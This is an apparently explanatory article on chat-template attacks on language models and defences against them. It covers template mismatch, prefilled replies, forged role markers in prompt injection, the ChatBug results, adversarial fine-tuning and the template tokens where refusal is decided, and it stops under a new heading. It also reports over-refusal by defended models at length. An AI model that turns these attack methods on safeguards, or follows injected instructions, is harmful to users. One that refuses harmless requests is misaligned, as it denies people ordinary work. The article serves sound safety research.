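# Defending deployed language models against chat-template attacks: why instruction tuning is not enough

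## Chat templates, and how they can be abused

A large language model is a program that continues text. Companies turn such models into assistants by training them further on example conversations, all written in one fixed format called the chat template. The template turns a conversation into a single sequence of symbols that marks who wrote what. Much of a model's training to refuse harmful requests works only while this format is intact. People who drop, alter or imitate the format can get answers that the model would otherwise withhold. They can also steer an AI agent, a model that uses tools such as a browser or an email account, by getting it to follow instructions in text that it should only have read.

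### How a template lays out a conversation

A program called the tokenizer first cuts the input into tokens, which are entries in a fixed vocabulary of words and pieces of words. The model then assigns a probability to every candidate for the next token, given all the tokens so far, which *Test-Time Safety Alignment* (2026) writes as $p(t_i \mid t_1, \dots, t_{i-1})$. The software picks one candidate, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again, until an end token comes up or the text reaches a length limit. A chatbot generates its whole reply this way. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, a documentation page for a popular library for running open models, describes it as the critical insight that all these models, chat-trained or not, "continue a sequence of tokens".

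A conversation therefore has to be turned into a sequence, which the template does with control tokens. A control token is a reserved vocabulary entry that marks a role or the start or end of a turn, and that ordinary text should not produce. The ordinary entries, which are words and pieces of words, are called subwords. A role is a label for the source of a message. The usual roles are system, for standing instructions from whoever runs the application; user, for the user's messages; assistant, for the model's messages; and tool, for results returned by a search engine, web page or program.

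Suppose that someone asks a chatbot for the capital of Peru and gets the right answer. The sequence runs as follows.

| Piece of the sequence | Symbol | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| turn-start token | $b$ | template |
| the role "user" | $r_1$ | template |
| What is the capital of Peru? | $m$ | the person |
| turn-end token | $e$ | template |
| turn-start token | $b$ | template |
| the role "assistant" | $r_2$ | template |
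| Lima. | | model |
| turn-end token | $e$ | model |

The prompt is everything before the answer. Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *ChatBug*, the study that gave the weakness described below its name, write it as

$$x = \underbrace{b \oplus r_1 \oplus m \oplus e}_{\text{user turn}} \oplus \underbrace{b \oplus r_2}_{\text{start of the reply}}.$$

The sign $\oplus$ joins token sequences. Hugging Face warns that without the last two pieces, a model may continue writing the user's question instead of answering it.

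Templates differ from model to model, even between chat models built from the same pretrained model. The Harmony format, which OpenAI (2025) published with its downloadable gpt-oss models, has seven control tokens and five roles, and it ranks the roles for cases where instructions conflict: system, developer, user, assistant, tool. OpenAI warns that gpt-oss will not work correctly in any other format. Such warnings are common in developers' documentation, but they concern the quality of the answers rather than safety, which depends on how the model learned the format.

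### What the training covers

Pretraining on a huge body of text produces a base model, which continues any document plausibly and has no particular habit of refusing. Instruction tuning comes next. A taxonomy of attacks on AI from NIST (2025), the US standards institute, describes the standard pipeline. Developers first train the base model to predict the tokens of ideal assistant responses, so it learns by imitation. People then compare alternative answers, a second model learns to predict which answer they prefer, and reinforcement learning adjusts the chat model towards answers that the second model scores highly. This preference stage teaches the chat model which of several possible answers is better, and for a request to help hurt someone, the better answer is usually a refusal.

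*Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (Ackerman and Panickssery, 2025) describes what a model learns about each role in a chat template. System text is authoritative and, in training, never contains harmful requests. Assistant text is the part that training optimises, so it stays within the developer's limits. User and tool text can contain anything, including insults, typing errors and harmful requests.

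Both stages use only well-formed conversations because a script applies the template to the whole data set before training starts. Hugging Face recommends this because it guarantees that the format used later will match the format used in training. A developer who wants a good assistant has no obvious reason to add broken conversations.

But for a harmful message $m$, this training raises the probability of a refusal given $b \oplus r_1 \oplus m \oplus e \oplus b \oplus r_2$, and does nothing directly to the probability given $m$ alone or $m$ in some other frame. Refusals may carry over to those cases because models generalise, but the developer has not trained for it, and how far they carry over varies. *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that instruction-tuned models were highly sensitive to the removal of the role markers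 and of the whole template, and that the effect differed from one model to another.

Training teaches a model to follow the chat template, but it does not force the person writing the input to do so. This was the central observation of Jiang and colleagues in 2024, and it is not specific to the models of that year. A model computes a continuation for any sequence of tokens, including sequences that no real conversation would produce. It has no built-in step that checks the format and rejects bad input, so any enforcement must come from the software around it. NIST traces many of the security problems of language models to the same cause, which is that instructions and data reach the model through one channel. It compares this to SQL injection, a decades-old flaw in which a database executes text that a stranger typed into a web form.

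### Mismatch, prefill and forged roles

*Template mismatch* occurs when a prompt's expected template is missing, altered or replaced by another. The attacker sends $b' \oplus r_1' \oplus m \oplus e' \oplus b' \oplus r_2'$, where any of the primed pieces may be different or absent. The message $m$ can stay the same word for word, whereas most jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to break its restrictions) reword the message and leave the template alone.

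*Prefill* is text that someone other than the model places at the start of the model's reply, which the model then continues. It leaves the template intact and appends the opening words $s$, giving $x \oplus s$. Developers can use it legitimately to get an answer in a strict data format by supplying the first few characters, and Hugging Face documents the technique for that purpose. An attacker can instead set $s$ to the opening of a compliant answer to a harmful request, because the most likely continuation of a compliant opening is more compliance. Jiang and colleagues call this "message overflow", and in their 2024 tests it raised the rate of harmful answers on all eight models they tried. For models that reason at length before answering, prefilling the answer in Hugging Face's library closes the reasoning block before generation begins, so a model that would have concluded from its reasoning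 that it should refuse cannot do that reasoning. A caller can also prefill the reasoning itself.

*Forged role markers* are text inside a message that looks like part of the template, so that untrusted material seems to end and a more trusted speaker seems to begin. A user can forge them in his own message, for example by pasting in a long fake dialogue in which an "assistant" answers harmful questions. Ackerman and Panickssery set out to weaken this attack. Attackers more often use forged markers for prompt injection, where they hide instructions in material that a model reads, such as a web page or a tool's output. NIST calls this *indirect* prompt injection, to distinguish it from cases where the user is the attacker.

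Forged markers make an injection much stronger. *Same Bytes, Different Authority* (Zhan, Song and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier experiment on AgentDojo, a set of test tasks for agents, in which wrapping the hidden instruction in the model's own template raised the attack's success rate from 5.18% to 32.05%. Part of this gain depends on whether the tokenizer turns the forged marker into a real control token, which a defender can change, but part does not. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) trained classifiers on models' internal activations to detect which role the model assigns to a text, and found that the text's wording and style counted for more than the tag around it. Models treat text in a tool result that sounds like a user much as if a user had written it, even without a forged marker.

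OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), its public statement of how its models should behave, gives tool outputs and quoted text no authority by default. Models should therefore ignore any instructions in them unless someone with authority has said otherwise. OpenAI acknowledges in the same document that its production models do not yet fully follow the Spec.

### Where the attacker stands

The abuses available to an attacker, and the defences that can stop them, depend on what the attacker controls. NIST distinguishes query access, resource control and model control, which correspond to three different kinds of attacker.

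An attacker with query access sends a hosted service a list of messages with their roles, and the provider's server builds the template around them. This prevents template mismatch attacks unless the service also accepts raw text. In 2024 Jiang and colleagues could run mismatch attacks on GPT-3.5 through Microsoft's cloud, but not on Google's Gemini or Anthropic's Claude, whose interfaces offered no way to do it. Prefill worked on all of them, though each provider decides whether its service allows it today. A caller may also be able to fabricate the model's earlier replies. OpenAI's Model Spec, for example, lets developers send "assistant" messages that the model never wrote. Every kind of defence is available against this attacker. The provider can retrain the model, control the tokenizer, refuse prefills, filter inputs and outputs, and close the accounts of people who keep trying.

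An attacker who can only write text that an agent will read has far fewer options. In the threat model of Zhan and colleagues, this attacker controls the contents of one tool result, but not the system prompt, the user message or how the server runs. That rules out mismatch and prefill attacks and leaves only injection, with or without forged roles. Whoever runs the agent can clean the tool result or change how the tokenizer encodes it, and can limit what the agent may do. The model's developer can train it to keep instructions and data apart. Closing accounts does little to help, since the attacker doesn't need one and the legitimate user is often the victim.

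The third position belongs to someone running an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download. This person writes the template, or leaves it out, and can start the reply with any words. Filters, cleaning and tokenizer settings are code on the attacker's own machine, and the attacker can delete them in a minute. Only defences inside the parameters remain, but NIST notes that an attacker with model control can fine-tune refusals away too. It seems that a defence in this setting can make misuse more laborious but cannot prevent it.

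A developer or other company that serves an open-weight model to customers can use the same defences as any other provider. It must also build the template correctly. OpenAI's *Verifying gpt-oss implementations* warns that prompts in the wrong format can cause "cascading generation issues". A provider that gets the format wrong creates a template mismatch for every customer, even without an attacker.

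### Counting successes

Studies of attacks and defences mostly report an attack success rate, which is the share of attempts in which a judge decides that the model did what the attacker wanted. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) represents a judge as a function $J(R; P) \in \{0, 1\}$ that takes a response $R$ and the harmful request $P$ and returns 1 for a success. The judge can be a person, a simple text search that counts any answer without a stock refusal phrase as a success, or another model. That model can be either a classifier built for the task or a general chat model with written scoring instructions.

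The measured success rate of an attack can depend heavily on the scoring method. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, scored the same attacks on three open-weight models in three ways. One attack translates the harmful request into a language that is rare in training data. Out of 150 cases, a search for refusal phrases counted 144 successes (96.0%), a trained classifier counted 94 (62.7%), and a chat model with scoring instructions counted 4 (2.7%). When the researchers read 50 answers selected from one of the models, they found that 31 only translated the request back into English. Phrase matching had counted such answers as successful attacks. The other two methods also disagreed on an attack built on nested science-fiction scenes, where the classifier found no successes and the chat model found 37.3%. Without human labels, nobody can say which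 was wrong.

The number of tries also matters. If each independent attempt succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $K$ attempts is $1 - (1-p)^K$. An attack that works 1% of the time has about a 60% chance of succeeding at least once in 90 tries. Nguyen and colleagues sent each of 50 harmful requests to Llama 2, a 2023 model, 100 times without a jailbreak. By the chat model's scoring, half of the requests succeeded at least once. Chouldechova and colleagues liken the careless use of such figures to comparing three-year survival under one treatment with two-year survival under another.

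Jordan (2026) used a more careful design in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*. Two models from other companies judged each reply, and Jordan counted compliance only where both agreed. Jordan also logged blocks by a provider's filter separately from refusals by the model. This matters when a hosted service looks robust, because a block by the filter is not evidence about the model's training. Prompt injection is easier to score. Zhan and colleagues count an attack as successful when the agent calls the tool that the attacker named, which a program can check.

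A low attack success rate means little by itself, because a model that refuses everything scores zero. A defence can also cause over-refusal, which *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026) defines as denying a query that "sounds harmful but is actually benign". To test for it, Ackerman and Panickssery ran their model, before and after the defence, on 200 requests that it should refuse and 200 harmless ones that look toxic, and compared the refusals. When Jordan ran six production models through several over-refusal test sets in August 2026, the classic sets were close to saturated, so a clean score on an old set is now weak evidence that a defence hasn't made a model too cautious.

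## The 2024 ChatBug experiment and the cost of adversarial fine-tuning

*ChatBug*, which Jiang and colleagues released in June 2024 and published at the AAAI conference in 2025, was the first systematic test of template abuse and of defences against it. The attack results are clear, but the evidence is weaker for the paper's conclusion that making a model safer also makes it less helpful. Later work has found a real drawback to such defences, though in an area that Jiang and colleagues did not examine.

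### Attacks on eight models

Jiang and colleagues sent the 520 harmful instructions in AdvBench, a public test set, to eight models, all of which are now old. Four were open-weight models, Vicuna 7B, Mistral 7B, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B, where "7B" means 7 billion parameters. The other four were the commercial models GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro, Claude 2.1 and Claude 3 Opus.

As a baseline, the ChatBug experiment sent each instruction as an ordinary request in the correct template. It then tested three template mismatches: no template, OpenAI's ChatML template, and Vicuna's very plain template. It also tested three kinds of prefill: a fixed affirmative opening of a few words, an opening tailored to the request, and a batch of five openings that an uncensored model wrote for each request.

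The researchers scored the replies with a list of refusal phrases and with Llama Guard 2, a classifier that Meta trained to recognise harmful text. On Vicuna without its template, the attack's success rate was 90.6% by the phrase list and 40.4% by the classifier, probably because a model without its template often rambles, and the phrase list counts rambling as a success even though it doesn't help the attacker. The table therefore gives the classifier's figures, in per cent, for the five models whose templates the researchers could alter.

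| Model | Ordinary request | No template | ChatML template | Vicuna template | Fixed prefill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 3.7 | 40.4 | 37.9 | its own | 89.4 |
| Mistral | 22.9 | 55.6 | 9.0 | 4.6 | 83.8 |
| Llama 2 | 0.0 | 12.7 | 3.3 | 0.0 | 36.4 |
| Llama 3 | 0.0 | 50.0 | 0.2 | 1.5 | 84.2 |
| GPT-3.5 | 6.3 | 76.9 | not tried | 77.7 | 51.0 |

Good behaviour on ordinary requests gave little protection. By the classifier's count, Claude 2.1 gave no harmful answers without an attack, but it answered 80.0% of requests harmfully when the attacker supplied the batch of generated openings. Claude 3 Opus went from 0.0% to 48.1% under the same attack. Abusing the template also made other jailbreaks more effective. On Llama 2, the most resistant of the open-weight models, a set of machine-written jailbreak prompts succeeded 7.3% of the time inside the correct template and 83.3% of the time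 without it.

The table's results for foreign templates are surprising. Llama 3 lost half its refusals when its template was removed, but almost none when another model's template replaced it. Mistral was safer with a foreign template than with its own. Jiang and colleagues concluded that safety training carries over from one template to another. It seems that these models needed only a prompt that looked like a conversation in order to refuse, not their exact format.

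That conclusion holds for three of the five models. Vicuna and GPT-3.5 did about as badly with a foreign template as with none. The researchers checked whether the tokenizer could explain this, since the open-weight models' tokenizers all break ChatML's markers into ordinary subwords. It could not, because Vicuna and Llama 2 have the same vocabulary, yet the ChatML attack worked more than ten times as often on Vicuna. Vicuna's developers also built it from Llama 2's base model, so the difference must lie in the training that followed.

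### Three defences on Vicuna

For the defences Jiang and colleagues used only Vicuna, which had the highest attack rates on average. They tested three.

A safety reminder adds a sentence before the conversation and another after the user's message, both telling the model to answer responsibly. SafeDecoding runs a second copy of the model, tuned for safety, and shifts the probabilities for the first few tokens of the reply towards that copy's. Adversarial fine-tuning trains the model further on attacked prompts paired with refusals. The researchers trained for 5 epochs and for 20, where an epoch is one pass through the training data. They left out separate classifiers that block bad inputs and outputs, which they expected to work but thought slow and prone to false alarms.

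The ChatBug experiment measured helpfulness with MT-Bench, a set of two-turn questions whose answers a strong model grades from 1 to 10. Each cell below gives the attack success rate in per cent, measured first by the phrase list and then by Llama Guard 2.

| Defence | Ordinary request | No template | ChatML template | Fixed prefill | Tailored prefill | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.6 / 3.7 | 90.6 / 40.4 | 52.3 / 37.9 | 98.5 / 89.4 | 90.4 / 88.5 | 6.28 |
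| Safety reminder | 5.4 / 5.8 | 23.3 / 16.3 | 3.8 / 2.7 | 78.8 / 63.3 | 70.4 / 86.2 | 6.07 |
| SafeDecoding | 0.2 / 0.0 | 75.4 / 55.0 | 5.0 / 3.3 | 96.2 / 90.0 | 56.3 / 83.7 | 5.93 |
| Fine-tuning, 5 epochs | 1.3 / 0.0 | 1.3 / 2.6 | 35.3 / 33.3 | 26.3 / 23.1 | 5.1 / 30.8 | 6.15 |
| Fine-tuning, 20 epochs | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 1.9 / 1.9 | 5.8 / 6.4 | 6.02 |

The reminder and SafeDecoding both stopped the ChatML attack but did little against prefill attacks. SafeDecoding's weakness against prefills is expected, because a prefill takes up the part of the reply where the method operates. When the template was missing, the classifier labelled 55.0% of replies harmful under SafeDecoding, compared with 40.4% without any defence.

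Fine-tuning for 20 epochs was the only defence that worked against every attack in the table. After 5 epochs, the ChatML attack still succeeded about a third of the time, far more often than it did against the reminder defence. The tailored prefill also had a 30.8% success rate when measured by Llama Guard but only 5.1% when measured by the phrase list, perhaps because some replies contained both a refusal phrase and harmful text.

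### How adversarial fine-tuning works

Adversarial training is older than chat models. Researchers developed it for image classifiers, which tiny changes to a picture can fool. The idea is to attack the model during training and to correct it on the attacked inputs. Xhonneux, Sordoni and colleagues, in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (2024), set out the usual form for language models, which minimises

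$$\mathbb{E}\big[\underbrace{-\log f_\theta(y \mid x')}_{\text{towards refusal}} + \underbrace{\log f_\theta(\hat y \mid x')}_{\text{away from harm}}\big] \;\underbrace{-\; \mathbb{E}\big[\log f_\theta(v \mid u)\big]}_{\text{staying useful}}.$$

Here $f_\theta$ is the probability that a model with parameters $\theta$ assigns to a reply, $x'$ is the attacked version of a harmful prompt, $y$ is a refusal, and $\hat y$ is a harmful answer. The request $u$ is harmless, and $v$ is a good answer to it. Earlier researchers had found that without this last term, a model can start refusing every prompt.

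The attacked prompt normally comes from a search. Among all the alterations $N(x)$ that the trainer allows, the search looks for the one that makes the harmful answer most likely,

$$x' = \arg\max_{z \in N(x)} \log f_\theta(\hat y \mid z),$$

and it starts afresh as the model changes. Methods differ mainly in what $N(x)$ contains. R2D2, an early method, searched for strings of tokens to append to the prompt, which took about 165 million passes through the model in one training run. Xhonneux and colleagues perturbed the embeddings instead, the lists of numbers into which a model converts its tokens. The results correspond to no real text, but a computer can find them in ten steps, and the whole training run needed at least 299 times less computation than R2D2's.

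The version in *ChatBug* was much simpler. Jiang and colleagues rewrote 60% of the AdvBench instructions as mismatch and prefill attacks, paired each with a stock refusal, and trained Vicuna to produce that refusal. They used the other 40% for testing. $N(x)$ was a short fixed list of broken templates and prefills, with no search, and the main runs used only the "towards refusal" term. They trained a LoRA adapter, a small set of added weights, and left the original parameters unchanged.

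The test therefore combined new requests with kinds of attack that the tuned model had seen in training. No attack succeeded after 20 epochs, so Vicuna did learn to refuse such requests, but this is little evidence of how it would handle kinds of template or opening that the training data lacked. The test was also small, since the percentages for the tuned models fit a set of 156 requests, fewer than the 208 that 40% of AdvBench would give. With no successes in 156 tries, the true success rate could still be close to 2%.

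Dékány, Balauca and colleagues (2025) found direct evidence in *MixAT* that training on a fixed list of attacks is a weakness. They trained models on reworded harmful requests with added embedding perturbations, and compared attacks computed during training with attacks prepared in advance on the original model. With attacks prepared in advance, the share of requests for which at least one test attack succeeded doubled to 25% on Zephyr 7B and rose from a quarter to 52.5% on Llama 3 8B. These figures do not transfer to *ChatBug*, because the attacks reworded the message and left the template unchanged, but the same weakness seems likely there.

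### Did safety cost helpfulness?

Jiang and colleagues concluded that adversarial training works but significantly reduces performance, and they called for new instruction-tuning methods to ease the trade-off. Their evidence is that Vicuna's MT-Bench score fell from 6.28 to 6.02. To show that this drop matters, they described the higher score as comparable to that of Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters and the lower one as worse than that of Llama 2 with 7 billion. This makes a quarter of a point seem equivalent to a tenfold difference in model size. But Xhonneux and colleagues measured 6.27 for the 7-billion-parameter model, almost the same as undefended Vicuna's score.

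The defence table does not fit well with the conclusion that making a model safer makes it less helpful, because across the four defences there is no sign that safer models scored worse. SafeDecoding lowered the helpfulness score by 0.35 points, a larger drop than 20 epochs of adversarial training caused, yet prefills worked nearly as well as before. The reminder lowered the score by 0.21 points, and 5 epochs of adversarial training lowered it by 0.13, the smallest drop of the four.

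An appendix to the study further weakens the evidence for a trade-off between safety and MT-Bench scores. Jiang and colleagues mixed ordinary requests and answers into the training data in different proportions. After 5 epochs, one mix scored 6.36 on MT-Bench, above the undefended model, with attack success rates close to those of the 5-epoch run in the main table. After 20 epochs, the same mix scored 5.26, and the fixed prefill succeeded 50.6% of the time by the classifier's count, up from 17.3% after 5. A different mix scored 5.37 and was even more vulnerable. (The study labels the first mix "80%" but describes that figure once as the benign share and once as the adversarial share, so the proportions are unclear.) Because scores can shift by a full point with the training settings, and sometimes fall along with safety, a drop of 0.26 does not show that making the model safer lowered its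 score. Jiang and colleagues wrote that many factors affect the MT-Bench score and left the search for good settings to later work.

The experiment shows that a developer can train one small model to resist known kinds of template attack, and that careless training damages the model. It does not establish how much helpfulness is lost for a given gain in safety. Jiang and colleagues also did not test for over-refusal, the most obvious drawback of training a model on refusals. MT-Bench would reveal little of this problem, because it consists of ordinary questions, few of which sound dangerous.

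### Safety with the template, usefulness without it

Xhonneux and colleagues found a different reason that other studies had missed over-refusal. Researchers were testing safety with the chat template and usefulness without it.

A model that refuses too much can look both safe and capable without anyone intending it, because safety and knowledge tests present their questions differently. Safety tests put harmful requests inside the chat template, as a user's would be. Standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, such as the large multiple-choice exam MMLU, date back to base models that had no template, and the usual software still presents the questions as bare text. A model that has learned to refuse nearly everything in a chat gets a perfect safety score, but without the template it loses much of its habit of refusing and answers the knowledge questions. On ARC, a set of school science questions,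 it cannot refuse at all, because the software only compares the probabilities of the listed answers. Users always reach the model through the template, so these knowledge scores don't show how capable it is in use.

By testing their own models without the correct chat template, the evaluators accidentally carried out the mismatch attack described in *ChatBug*. The mismatch makes models less likely to refuse, so it lets harmful requests through and also hides the models' tendency to refuse harmless ones.

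R2D2 was the clearest case of adversarial training making a model refuse harmless requests. The Zephyr model trained with it scored 61.7 on MMLU, slightly above ordinary Zephyr's 60.3. Xhonneux and colleagues then wrote 40 harmless requests, such as asking for a story or for how to bake a chocolate cake, and sent them in the chat template. Ordinary Zephyr answered all of them, while the R2D2 version answered 42.5%. When they also put 5,700 MMLU questions into the template, the R2D2 model refused 308, on harmless subjects. One of the Zephyr models trained with their own method refused 217.

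The wording of the requests explained part of the over-refusal. The harmful training examples were nearly all blunt commands, and the harmless requests deliberately copied that style. The R2D2 model refused a command to tell a story but complied when asked politely whether it could tell one. It also complied with harmful requests when they were worded politely. The model had partly learned to refuse commands, so it could still do well on a test such as MT-Bench, which uses the template but phrases its questions differently. Jiang and colleagues avoided the template error by choosing MT-Bench, but that test could not have revealed this kind of over-refusal.

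### The trade-off on newer models

Dékány and colleagues repeated the comparison in 2025 on models of up to 32 billion parameters and included XSTest among their measures. XSTest has 250 harmless requests that sound dangerous, which a good model should answer. The results for Qwen2.5-32B, an open-weight model from 2024, are given below in per cent, with MT-Bench scaled to 100.

| Training | Requests broken by any attack | MMLU | MT-Bench | Harmless XSTest requests answered |
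|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 100.0 | 81.1 | 85.4 | 98.8 |
| Reworded attacks only | 100.0 | 80.8 | 71.6 | 92.0 |
| Embedding attacks only | 82.5 | 79.7 | 72.4 | 42.0 |
| Both combined (MixAT) | 7.5 | 80.7 | 70.3 | 47.2 |

The model's MMLU score hardly changes, but the share of harmless requests it answers falls by more than half, so MMLU alone does not show what the model loses in becoming more robust. The trade-off that Jiang and colleagues suspected does exist, and it is far larger than the quarter-point drop on MT-Bench suggests.

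The table also shows that the trade-off between safety and helpfulness depends on the training method. Training on embedding attacks alone produced the most over-refusal and still left 82.5% of the harmful requests breakable. MixAT produced a far safer model that answered slightly more of the harmless requests. Even training only on reworded attacks, which gave no protection by the "any attack" measure, lowered the MT-Bench score by about 14 points. That loss seems to come from fine-tuning an already well-trained model on new data, regardless of what the data teach about safety. Something similar may have happened to Vicuna. Dékány and colleagues warn that both training and evaluation are noisy, and they used only 40 harmful requests, so each one counts for 2.5 points. The differences in this table are large enough to hold up despite that.

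Developers can also adjust the balance between robustness and usefulness after training, with little compute. The training changes only the weights of a LoRA adapter, so a developer can multiply those weights by a constant. On Zephyr, constants between 0.5 and 1 kept most of the robustness with little loss of usefulness, but above 1 the model began to refuse far too often.

Variety in the training attacks appears to matter more than strength. Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) argue in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* that earlier methods prepare a model for the worst distortions of a few prompts but leave it vulnerable to simple rewordings, such as putting a request in the past tense. They generated training prompts with a diffusion language model, which can fill in text in any order and so can write many natural prompts that might have led to a given harmful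 answer. On Llama 3 8B, at least one of their attacks succeeded on 77% of requests after MixAT training and 36% after theirs, while the two models answered about the same share of XSTest prompts (45.6% and 46.4%). Raising the number of generated prompts per harmful topic from 1 to 16 cut the success rate of their strongest attack from 54% to 22% without changing the XSTest score.

However, even the better method left the model answering fewer XSTest prompts than the undefended model, which answered 66.0% in this study. Dékány and colleagues had measured 98.0% for the same undefended model, so XSTest scores are comparable only within one study. MMLU scores again did not reflect this loss, at 63.8% before training and 63.9% after.

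Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026), in *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, changed how the losses on the training examples add up. In essence they replace the average loss with

$$\tau \log \mathbb{E}\big[\exp(\mathcal{L}/\tau)\big],$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss on one example. With a large $\tau$ this is close to the plain average, and with a small one the hardest examples dominate. On Llama 3 8B one variant brought attack success down to zero, and the model then answered only 65% of a set of 40 simple harmless requests. Another variant, built on MixAT, cut attack success from 3.1% to 1.25% while its average usefulness score rose from 80.7 to 83.2. The same change to the loss led to either result, depending on the training method around it and on how the program set $\tau$.

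The kinds of harmless questions a model refuses seem to depend on the attacks used in its training. *CHASE* (2026) trained an attacking model by reinforcement learning to rewrite harmful requests, then trained a defender on the rewrites. The defender answered more than 60% of the harmless factual questions in XSTest, but refused over 70% of the harmless questions that used figurative language, asked about the privacy of fictional characters, or described a safe activity as a game or story. *CHASE* attributes these refusals to the training attacks, which relied on framing.

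If over-refusal follows the form of the training attacks, a model trained as Jiang and colleagues trained theirs should refuse too much mostly when the template is broken or when someone else has begun the reply, though none of these studies tested this. Ordinary users of a hosted chatbot never send such prompts. The needless refusals would affect developers who prefill replies for honest reasons and customers of a provider that builds the template wrongly. Adversarial training against template abuse could therefore cause fewer needless refusals than training against clever wording. Testing this would require sending harmless requests in broken templates to a tuned model. The retests by Dékány, Hu and Zhang and their colleagues all use attacks that rely on wording and leave the template intact.

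Adversarial fine-tuning does not have to make a model much less useful. *AdvChain* (2025) trained reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer, on examples in which the reasoning goes wrong and then corrects itself, including cases where it hesitates too long over a harmless request. The paper reports much less over-refusal than in models with conventional safety tuning, though this is an easier comparison than one with the untuned model. The effect on ability was small. For a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model, one mathematics score rose from 92.8 to 93.4, a harder one fell from 51.3 to 49.3, and a coding score fell from 37.6 to 36.5.

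A comparison across finished models supports the same conclusion. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, measured 21 open-weight models for over-refusal and for harmful answers and found almost no correlation between the two ($r = -0.032$). On one test set, Llama 3 8B refused 11.12% of harmless requests and gave harmful output on 0.30% of harmful ones. Both rates were lower for Qwen2.5-7B (0.80% and 0.16%) and higher for Airavata, a model for Indian languages (40.70% and 11.70%). A correlation between models from different developers does not show what happens when one developer tunes one model harder. They also sent their prompts in each model's own template wherever it had one, so the low rates do not show how those models behave without it.

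## Defences built on the template tokens where refusal is decided

Two 2025 papers traced refusal to the template region, the few template tokens between the end of the user's message and the start of the model's reply, and built opposite defences on it. *Why Safeguarded Ships Run Aground?* (Leong, Yin and colleagues, 2025) treats the model's reliance on these tokens as a weakness and tries to reduce it. *Any-Depth Alignment* (Zhang, Estornell and colleagues, 2025) reinserts the same tokens into the reply while the model is writing it, so that the model judges the request again. Both defences work well against existing attacks, but neither paper reports testing against attacks designed with its defence in mind.

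### Where the model looks before it refuses

For every token, a language model computes a list of numbers, called an activation, at each of its layers. Components called attention heads carry information from one token to another. A head assigns weights that sum to 1 to the current token and all earlier ones, then combines information from their activations in those proportions. Because a head cannot use later tokens, only the template tokens after the user's message, $e \oplus b \oplus r_2$ in the notation used above, can carry information from any part of it. The model generates the first token of its reply from the activation at the last of these template tokens.

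Leong and colleagues suspected that models judge a request mainly by what these few tokens have gathered. They studied six open-weight chat models with 2 to 9 billion parameters, from the Gemma 2, Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral families. They paired harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a public test set, with harmless requests of exactly the same length in tokens. For each head $h$ in layer $\ell$, they added up the weight that the final template token gives to a region $R$, averaged this over the requests, and took the difference:

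$$\delta_R(\ell,h) = \alpha_R^{\text{harmful}}(\ell,h) - \alpha_R^{\text{harmless}}(\ell,h).$$

A positive value means the head attends more to the region when the request is harmful. Across the models, attention in the heads with large shifts tended to move from the message to the template region. One head in Llama 3 8B attended to a noun in the message when the request was harmless and to the role token "assistant" when it was harmful.

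The average shift was small. In Llama 3 8B, the template region gained 0.045 of the attention weight and the message lost 0.05. Llama 2 fits the pattern poorly, since its message lost 0.178 but the template region gained only 0.025. Most of the remaining weight went to the first token of the sequence, which heads often attend to when no other token is relevant.

### Activation patching

Attention weights show where a head looks, but not whether the model's decision depends on what it finds there. To test that, Leong and colleagues used activation patching. The method runs a model on one input, replaces some of its internal values with those from a second input, and measures how much the outcome changes. The change is called the indirect effect:

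$$\mathrm{IE}(m; r; x_{\text{clean}}, x_{\text{patch}}) = m\big(x_{\text{clean}} \mid \mathrm{do}(r = r_{\text{patch}})\big) - m(x_{\text{clean}}).$$

Here $x_{\text{clean}}$ is the harmful request and $x_{\text{patch}}$ is the harmless request paired with it. $r$ is an internal value of the model, and $r_{\text{patch}}$ is that value on the harmless request. The "do" means that the researcher overwrites $r$ with $r_{\text{patch}}$ and lets the rest of the computation run. The number $m$ measures the model's tendency to comply. If overwriting $r$ raises $m$ a lot, the model's tendency to refuse depended on $r$.

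Generating and judging a full reply for each of thousands of patches would take too long, so the researchers used a faster substitute for $m$. They averaged the last-layer activations at the final template token separately for harmless and harmful requests, then subtracted the harmful average from the harmless one to get a direction $d^+$. The substitute is $m(x) = x_T^L \cdot d^+$, where $x_T^L$ is the activation at the final token $T$ in the last layer $L$. This is a linear probe, a detector that computes one weighted sum of an activation, and it distinguished harmful from harmless requests with 98.7% accuracy in cross-validation.

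They then patched what the heads fetch from each region separately. They ranked the heads by their effect when both regions were patched together, then patched progressively more of them, starting with the most important, once for the message only and once for the template region only. They left the final token alone because the probe reads it directly. Patching the template region in a few heads moved the measure far towards compliance. Patching the message did little, and in most models a wide gap remained however many heads they patched.

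The models still use the message, since the template tokens get their information from it. The experiment shows only that the final token relies more on the template tokens' summary than on the message itself. The probe measures the model's estimate of how harmful a request is, which is closely related to refusal but not the same thing.

A second experiment dealt with that objection by letting the models write full replies to harmful requests from the HarmBench test set. Throughout each reply, the researchers overwrote the template region's contents with those from a harmless request, but left the message unchanged. The models complied about as often as under established jailbreaks, or more often. The difference was largest for the 8-billion and 3-billion Llama 3 models, which resisted the other attacks best. Leong and colleagues infer that what looks like stronger safety training may be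 a heavier reliance on the shortcut. Some patched replies opened with words that suited the harmless request before fulfilling the harmful one.

The finding may explain why Llama 3, in the ChatBug experiment, refused far less often without a template than with a foreign one. A foreign template still puts some tokens between the message and the reply, where the model can decide whether to refuse, while a missing template leaves none. This is a guess, because Vicuna and GPT-3.5 did badly in both cases and Leong and colleagues did not test template mismatch.

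### What a jailbreak does to the signal

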